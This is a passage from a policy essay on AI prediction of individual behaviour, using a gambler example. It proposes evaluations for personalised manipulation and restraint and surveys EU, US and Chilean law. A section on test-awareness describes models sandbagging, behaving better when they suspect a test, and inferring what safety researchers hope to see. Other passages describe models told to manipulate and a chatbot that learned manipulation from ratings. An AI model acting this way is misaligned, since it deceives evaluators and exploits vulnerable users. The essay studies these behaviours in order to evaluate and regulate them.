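Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of the replies from the model not told to. Yet the model told to manipulate was not significantly more successful on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, it did significantly better on three of twelve outcomes.

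People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it attacked other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the tactic and the smaller change in views.

The counts of tactics are also uncertain, because the language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Even so, the result gives reason not to rely on counting tactics as a simple safety test, since a model can use few recognisable tricks and still be very effective at moving people towards a harmful choice. For example, a casino's assistant could persuade our bettor to gamble using only true facts about tonight's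 odds.

Akbulut and colleagues showed that a model can influence strangers in a short conversation. They did not give the model a profile of each participant, so their study can't show whether profiles would have increased that influence. They leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future research.

### A category of its own?

The best argument for a separate category is that prediction can do harm without manipulation. An employer might reject an applicant because a model predicts depression, or a government might arrest someone before a protest that a model predicts they will attend. Neither is trying to change the person's mind, so even excellent tests for manipulation would not detect the ability they rely on. Developers could also measure prediction before anyone builds a product that exploits it.

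A threshold for the ability to predict people would be hard to set. Any useful assistant predicts what its user wants, so a low threshold would cover every useful assistant, while a high one might be crossed too late to prevent harm. Much of the ability also comes from data about the person rather than from the model. LongNAP predicted people's phone use far better after training on two weeks of each person's own records. A model that looks harmless in the laboratory could likewise become much better at predicting someone once a company connects it to their messages.

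OpenAI's framework partly addresses this, since a significant change in how the company deploys a model, such as a major new feature, can require a new assessment. For predictions about people, adding long-term memory or access to a user's screen should count as such a change.

Treating prediction as one input to manipulation would be simpler than evaluating it separately. Developers already have to assess manipulation, so they could add a version with personal data to their existing tests. If personal data made a model no more persuasive, there would be little reason for most fears about targeted influence. This approach would miss surveillance and discrimination, but those harms depend heavily on who uses the system, which a test of the model can't determine.

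A third view is that the ability is mainly protective, because an assistant needs it to avoid doing things its user would object to. The off-switch game only partly supports this view, because a system has less reason to defer to people as it becomes better at predicting them, or merely more confident in its predictions.

Calling an ability dangerous doesn't mean developers have to remove it, though people who take the protective view also worry that they will. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, and OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. A developer could keep a model's ability to recognise that someone is about to relapse while preventing advertisers from using it.

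On balance, developers should treat prediction as a supporting ability, testing it together with manipulation and again whenever a product gains access to much more personal data. They would have to publish results for both senses of "safety-relevant", so that outsiders can see whether a model is good at predicting people and what it does with the predictions. They would not need a new threshold for catastrophe.

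### A possible set of tests

Five measurements would cover most of what a developer needs to know. Researchers have already used versions of most of them separately.

#### Individual lift

The developer would recruit adults who agree to share some of their records. The model would then predict several of each person's acts, such as whether they will exercise tomorrow or reply to a message tonight. It would make each prediction four times, using the person's own data, only their demographics, no personal information, and a stranger's data. Comparing the predictions made with the person's own data to those made with a stranger's would show whether the model is using information about the person or just benefiting from a longer prompt.

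Results should include both accuracy and the correlation between predicted and actual behavior across people, because a digital twin can be 75% accurate while capturing almost nothing specific to the person it models. Some of the acts tested should have no close parallel in that person's records, because otherwise the test would measure how well the model extends a habit. That is useful to know, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model predicts behavior in new situations.

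#### Lead time

Evaluations should test the same predictions five minutes, an hour, a day and two weeks ahead. The alcohol models lost surprisingly little accuracy between one day and two weeks, while LongNAP predicted only about two minutes ahead. Longer lead times give a support service time to arrange help and a seller time to prepare an offer, so a developer should report how quickly the individual lift declines as the lead time grows.

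#### Calibration

The Brier score, which Shaikh and colleagues used to test Gumbo's user model, measures calibration along with how well the forecasts separate people who act from those who don't. It means little without a comparison, so a better figure is

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of always giving the base rate)

A skill of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the base rate. Gumbo's user model had a skill of about 0.07 in its first trial and about −0.7 in the later one. Developers should also report these figures separately for groups such as older people and non-native speakers, since a good average can hide poor forecasts for a minority.

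#### Added influence from personal data

The developer could use the design of Akbulut and colleagues and add a group, so that the same model argues for a position with some participants after reading their profiles and with others knowing nothing about them. A further experiment should send the same message either at a random time or at a time the model has chosen.

These experiments need to be large. In the policy studies, when the non-deceptive model argued against people's views, about 46% of them changed sides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 49%, a developer would need about 4,300 such people in each group. Akbulut and colleagues had about 500. Detecting a rise to 56% would take only about 390 per group. A small study that finds no benefit from personal data would rule out a large effect but not a modest one, and a modest effect could matter with hundreds of millions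 of users.

Ethics limits the test more than money does, because nobody should tempt recovering gamblers to find out how easily they give in. Researchers can instead study milder temptations, such as snacks or an extra episode of a series, with people who know that the study may try to influence them. The results will be only a rough guide to addiction.

#### Restraint

The last test asks whether a model will exploit a predicted weakness when someone tells it to. The tester could present our bettor's situation in three versions:

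- The company running the assistant tells the model to sell bets when the user is most likely to give in.
- The company sets a sales target and supplies the user's history, which makes the weak moments obvious, but doesn't mention them.
- The user asks the model to recognise weak moments and help them resist.

A well-behaved model would refuse in the first version, avoid using the weakness in the second, and help in the third. Without the third version, a model could pass by refusing to discuss gambling at all, which would be useless to someone who wants to stop.

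Evaluators can test for exploitation by running each case twice, once with a vulnerable user and once with a user who is identical except for the vulnerability. If the model sends the vulnerable user more offers, or times them differently, it is exploiting the vulnerability. Counting manipulative phrases would not be enough, because a model can do this even when every sentence is polite and true.

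If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million similar conversations. The trials should use real people where this is safe, because simulated ones can distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with a language model, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies, up from 30.3% with real people.

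The measurements have to stay separate, because a combined score would hide important differences between models. A model with high individual lift, good calibration and reliable restraint could be an excellent assistant for our bettor. If a model had the same lift but poor restraint, that would be a good reason to deny it access to people's private messages.

The tests require intimate data, so a careless developer could violate people's privacy while running them. Participants should be able to see what the model inferred about them, and the developer should delete the data afterwards. Outside testers should run at least the restraint test, because a company that sells advertising has an interest in the result.

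### When the model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. OpenAI's research categories include "sandbagging", which means responding to a test in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions.

A model that hid its ability to predict people would score too low on individual lift and lead time. OpenAI proposes either drawing out the full ability or assuming a cautious upper estimate of it. To draw it out, a tester could train a copy of the model on the prediction task, as a company that wanted the best possible forecasts would do anyway.

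Restraint is harder to check, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Suppose a model exploits the bettor in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and 8% of those where it doesn't. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten trials, its overall failure rate will be 1.7%, but the 8% rate better predicts how it would treat a real customer. Where testers can read the model's reasoning, they should look for signs of suspicion and report the two kinds of cases separately. They should also vary how artificial the situation looks and see whether the model's restraint changes.

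A model that can infer what a gambler will do from a few messages may also infer what a safety researcher hopes to see, and may behave that way during testing. Developers should therefore be less confident in a model's good score for restraint if it also scores high on predicting individuals.

Monitoring after release is most useful here as a check on the tests. With users' permission, a developer could compare how its assistant treats people it predicts are about to give in to an impulse with how it treats everyone else, and check the difference against the restraint test's results. If the assistant is less restrained with customers than it was with testers, the developer should withdraw the assistant's access to personal data until the cause is known.

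## Legal and technical limits on acting on predictions

A developer that finds its assistant exploiting people can cut off the assistant's access to their data. But it may prefer not to if the exploitation is profitable, which is one reason to have laws. Laws can restrict what data companies collect about people, what they infer from it, or how they act on those inferences. Our bettor is harmed only when somebody acts on the prediction, but several of the newest laws deal with data collection, particularly brain recordings.

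### Collecting brain data

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, later sued Emotiv, a US company that had sold him an EEG headset. Emotiv stored his recordings, but he could not export them without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. The amendment remains in force, and the case shows that a court can enforce this kind of protection against a foreign company selling a consumer product. But the case concerned stored recordings, which nobody had used to predict what Girardi would do.

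At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. There is also a national bill and a set of international recommendations.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Requires consent to process neural data, if the company uses the data to identify people | In force since 2024 |
| California | Lets people limit how companies use their neural data | In force since January 2025 |
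| Montana | Adds neural data to a law on genetic privacy | In force since October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Treats data from the central nervous system as sensitive | In force since July 2026 |
| MIND Act (US Senate) | Would make the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and recommend rules | Introduced in September 2025, still a proposal |
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology | Advises governments on protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought | Adopted in November 2025, not binding |

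If Congress does not pass the MIND Act before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if it passed, it would start with a study and give the bettor no new rights.

Suppose three companies each conclude at 23:35 that our bettor is about to give in, one using a headband, another typing speed, and the third bank transactions. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it covers only the headband company. Montana's definition excludes physical effects of brain activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate, which a camera or a watch can detect. These definitions support Farahany and Ienca's criticism that such laws cover raw recordings but not inferences.

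The inferences have some protection. California's general privacy law treats a profile of someone's preferences or behaviour as personal information, so the bettor could ask to see it. UNESCO's recommendation also covers other data that reveal mental states, but no government has to follow it.

### Inferring moods, intentions and crimes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests, reliability or behaviour. The definition doesn't depend on the source of the data, so all three companies would be profiling the bettor. Each would need a legal basis, such as consent, and would have to tell the bettor what it was doing. If the bettor objected to profiling for direct marketing, the company would have to stop, but people can object only to profiles they know about.

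The EU bans the inference itself for a few purposes. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, lists prohibited practices. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, explain how the European Commission interprets the list. They recommend a narrow reading because a violation can bring the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

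The ban on inferring emotions at work or school applies when:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that infers a person's emotions
- the system works from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, typing rhythm or EEG
- the person is at work or in education, or applying for a place
- there is no medical or safety reason for doing it.

The European Commission interprets "emotions" to include intentions, so an employer may not infer from typing rhythm that someone means to resign. Drawing the same conclusion from the wording of their emails would not break this ban, because text is not biometric data. A call centre may track anger in its customers but not in its employees. A supermarket may use cameras to try to identify customers who are about to commit a robbery, provided that it has safeguards and does not track its staff.

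The medical and safety exception is narrow and does not let employers monitor general stress or look for depression, so the company in Mühlhoff's example, which predicts job applicants' mental health from their voices, would probably be breaking EU law. Detecting a tired driver is lawful because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. A casino's app could read our bettor's face through their phone's camera at home without breaching this ban.

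Another ban covers supplying or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence, if the system bases the assessment solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Police may not, for example, predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car. They are probably also barred from rating a child as a likely offender because a brother or friend has a high score.

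The word "solely" narrows the ban. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to a crime. The Commission says anything police add to a profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so having an officer merely approve every score would not make the system lawful. A message describing a plan to kill a named person probably counts as a verifiable fact linked directly to a crime, so the ban is unlikely to stop a chatbot company from reporting it. Chicago's list would have been harder to defend because it ranked people who had threatened nobody.

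The AI Act's ban does not cover predictions about places, administrative offences or self-harm. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for national security, which could include one that predicts who will join a protest. Police systems that assess people's risk of offending but fall outside the ban count as "high-risk", and their users must assign trained people to oversee them. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027.

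### Acting on a weak moment

Tech Policy Press' *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* argues that AI agents may start acting without instructions, and that personalisation will then turn into "anticipatory persuasion". Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act address the worst forms of such persuasion.

The ban on manipulation applies when someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that:

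- uses subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques
- aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The Commission says it covers systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken proper steps to prevent serious harm.

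The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being deep in debt can count, but loneliness does not. The bettor might therefore be protected if they were heavily in debt, but not if they were only tired and upset. A gambling disorder might qualify as a disability, since the term includes long-term mental impairments.

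Most commercial uses are likely to fall short of the "significant harm" condition. The Commission counts financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people suffer it, how vulnerable they are and how it accumulates. The harm need not come quickly, which matters for addiction. The rules apply to the bettor roughly as follows.

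| What happens | Banned by Article 5? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A casino's labelled advert wins an ordinary auction at 23:40 | Probably not | Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself |
| An assistant secretly detects low mood and makes one betting offer | Probably not | The technique is manipulative, but one bet is unlikely to do significant harm |
| The assistant does this for months and the bettor loses their savings | Probably | Manipulation leads to serious financial harm |
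| A lender aims ruinous loans at the bettor because they are over-indebted | Probably | The lender exploits an economic situation |
| An assistant secretly steers the bettor away from betting | Probably not | Significant harm is unlikely |

The second row closely follows one of the Commission's examples, in which an advertiser secretly reads people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but Article 5 prohibits manipulation only if it is likely to do significant harm.

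The last row is based on another example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission accepts this because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. That seems too permissive, because someone who has asked for help to stop betting can be told how the help works, and someone who has not asked has a good reason to object to secret treatment. Article 5 protects people only from manipulation that harms them.

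Even the case in the third row could be hard to prove. The bettor was betting before the offers began, so an authority would have to show that the offers plausibly caused the losses. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar customers who received no offers, which only the company could easily produce.

A practice that Article 5 of the AI Act permits may still be illegal under other rules. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, even if the practices cause no significant harm. But courts assume that this consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, which is a poor description of someone at their weakest moment. Under the AI Act, the Commission allows authorities to consider the particular person when the manipulation is personalised. The EU's Digital Services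 Act also forbids online platforms from using "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead or pressure users.

Data-protection law also limits some adverts. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a large social network needed users' consent to personalise adverts with data about what they did outside the network. The bettor in our example may well have given that consent.

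### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, including by profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

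Under this rule, a bank could not normally let software refuse the bettor a mortgage because it predicted they would gamble. The company that supplied the prediction might also be liable, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A betting advert would rarely have a significant enough effect for the rule to apply. The bettor's advance instruction to block payments to betting sites would probably count as explicit consent, as long as they understood what they were agreeing to.

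The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that an automated decision might satisfy one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR while using a practice that the AI Act bans. The AI Act provides that it "shall not affect" the GDPR, and it is unclear which law would prevail.

The Future of Privacy Forum also found that, a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action to enforce them. This could mean that companies have dropped the worst practices, or that nobody has looked hard for violations. Responsibility for enforcement is divided among regulators. Under a draft law that Ireland published in February 2026, the central bank would enforce the bans in financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission in employment, while the media and data-protection regulators would share much of the rest. Anyone affected can complain, but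 our bettor would first have to work out which regulator handles the complaint.

### Prices set from personal data

A seller who can predict how much someone is willing to pay can charge them more. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) forbids this for groceries. Ceryanek (2026) reported in *Two new Maryland laws take effect, targeting grocery pricing and protecting cash* that the act took effect on 1 October.

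According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the law bars food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery services from using personal data to set a higher price for food exempt from sales tax. It also bars them from using data about characteristics such as race to deny someone an advantage that other customers get. Shops may still charge different prices because of shipping costs or local supply and demand, and may run promotions, loyalty schemes and offers in which customers agree to give data in exchange for a price.

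The exceptions allow much of what the law forbids. Suppose a shop that charges everyone $4 for cereal raises the shelf price to $5, then sends a $1 coupon to the customers it thinks might shop elsewhere. The customers it expects to buy anyway now pay $1 more because of a prediction about them. The law appears to permit this as a promotion or loyalty benefit.

Enforcement is lenient because the attorney general's office must give a shop 45 days to correct a violation and cannot take action if the shop does so, and shoppers cannot sue. A shop that breaks the law until it is caught and then stops may therefore pay nothing. One that persists can be fined up to $10,000 for each violation and $25,000 for each repeat violation.

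New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act bars businesses from charging people different prices for identical products based on what an algorithm predicts they are willing or able to pay, according to the State of New Jersey. EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) describes it as a ban for groceries and the third state law to curb such pricing, after Maryland's and Connecticut's. Skadden (2026) reports that the law takes effect in August 2027 and is the first to let consumers sue.

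Regulating price first is sensible because two shoppers can compare receipts. They would find it much harder to notice that a shop had timed its offers to their weak moments, and Maryland's law does not restrict timing.

### A duty of loyalty

Farahany and colleagues have proposed placing a fiduciary duty on developers. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act loyally in a client's interest and may not profit at the client's expense. This duty would give our bettor more protection than Article 5 does. Selling a casino information about the bettor's weak moment would be disloyal even if the bettor lost only $5, whether the evidence came from their brain or their bank account.

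Like the role norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, the duty would rule out that sale without anyone having to decide whether the bettor should bet. It would help less in deciding whether to block the app, though a loyal adviser does not usually have the right to overrule a competent adult.

The main difficulty with the duty is that it conflicts with advertising. A company whose assistant is funded by adverts has to satisfy advertisers as well as users, and its managers also answer to shareholders. A strict duty could end free assistants that many people value, but a duty that users could waive by accepting the terms of service would achieve little. Lawmakers could instead forbid waivers for a short list of uses, such as timing sales offers to coincide with a predicted lapse in self-control.

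The duty would apply only to the assistant's developer, so it would also miss some others who profit, such as a casino that buys ordinary adverts and learns from its own sales when a customer tends to give in.

### Keeping human weaknesses out of training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes restrictions on AI training data, which he calls "datarails". He would ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from the data, including work on loss aversion, anchoring, framing and present bias (the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards). He notes that Colorado's consent rule protects a person's own neural data but doesn't stop a company from training a model on research about everyone's brain.

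Skladany's main argument is that controlling a model's output won't work, because people keep finding ways around the restrictions and subtle manipulation is hard to recognise when it happens. Developers have time to check text thoroughly before training a model on it. To enforce the ban, he suggests that companies document what they removed and open random samples of their data to inspection, and that governments pay hackers to find models that still contain the forbidden knowledge. He concedes that a model might rediscover human weaknesses from ordinary conversation, but thinks this doesn't justify training it on texts that explain them.

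The rediscovery problem is worse than he acknowledges. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned from thumbs-up ratings which users to encourage, and click rates alone can lead an advert auction to favour casinos late at night. Novels, advice columns and gambling forums are full of people giving in to temptation, so a developer who removed everything that could teach a model about human weakness would have little human writing left.

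The ban could also remove protective knowledge. An assistant with knowledge of present bias can recognize why someone would ask at lunchtime for a block they will hate at 23:40. Without that knowledge, it might treat the later request to lift the block as a simple change of mind. It would also be worse at warning people about manipulative offers and at explaining to the bettor why "win back your losses" works so well.

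Skladany suggests exceptions for medical research and specialised educational tools. But he wants the educational tools isolated from the internet and from other AI programs, which would rule out a phone assistant that must detect when a betting app opens. A recovery app might need a similar exception and would face the same difficulty.

Lawmakers could more easily defend a narrower rule that forbids companies to train sales systems on records of when particular people relapsed, gave up on a resolution or tried to exclude themselves from gambling. A recovery service could still train its systems on such records with its users' permission, and developers could still train any model on text about loss aversion.

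### What engineers can build

Engineers can add several safeguards that would help the bettor without waiting for lawmakers. These work best in combination because each one misses some cases.

**Processing on the device.** An assistant could make its predictions on the phone, so that messages and typing patterns never reach the company's servers. This protects the bettor from data breaches and from employees who might look at the data. Software on the phone could still choose the casino's advert at 23:40, and the casino would gain the sale without seeing the data.

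One safeguard is to keep predictions away from companies that could profit from them. A gambling recovery app, for example, could deny advertisers access to a user's risk score. But the advertising system might still learn from clicks when the user is vulnerable. The app could also reveal the score indirectly. If it hid betting adverts only when the risk was high, a casino could notice when its adverts disappeared and infer that the user was tempted. Hiding the adverts all the time would prevent this.

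A system that helps someone stop gambling could delete the inference "likely to bet tonight" the next morning, so that it doesn't become a permanent label that an insurer might see. This achieves little if the company keeps the bank transactions and can rebuild the inference from them. Deleting the transactions too would be safer, but the system would be less able to help, since past lapses are among the best predictors of future ones. A model trained on the deleted data may also retain the pattern.

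**Confirmation before consequential acts.** Asking before every payment or message stops an assistant from acting on a wrong guess. It does little to stop an impulse, because the bettor would probably still confirm at 23:40. People who see too many requests start approving them without reading, so designers should require confirmation only for acts that are expensive or hard to undo.

A payment service could delay the first deposit to any new betting site until the following afternoon. The urge to gamble may pass by then, but the site could use the time to send reminders and bonuses, so its marketing needs to stop during the delay. Delays are unsuitable in emergencies and for devices that have to work quickly, such as an implant that lets someone join a conversation.

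A system that acts on predictions could keep a log that its users can inspect and correct. An entry might read "23:36, inferred a likely bet from two small transfers, showed a warning", and the bettor could reply that they had only wanted to withdraw their balance. Such a record would help them contest a decision, and could help an authority show that offers had caused losses. Few people would read the 504 predictions that an assistant could make in a week of evenings, so the log should first list those that changed what the system did. If a language model writes the explanations, they may not give the real reasons for its actions. A log of someone's weak moments is also dangerous if a controlling partner can open the phone that stores it.

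**A mental password.** The password on the Stanford speech implant acts earlier than the other measures, because a locked decoder does not turn inner speech into words. Once the decoder is on, however, it may output a passing thought about betting along with everything else, and the user has to remember to switch it off. The password also controls only the decoder, so the electrodes can keep recording while it is locked. If the company keeps those recordings, it could later run a different decoder on them without the password.
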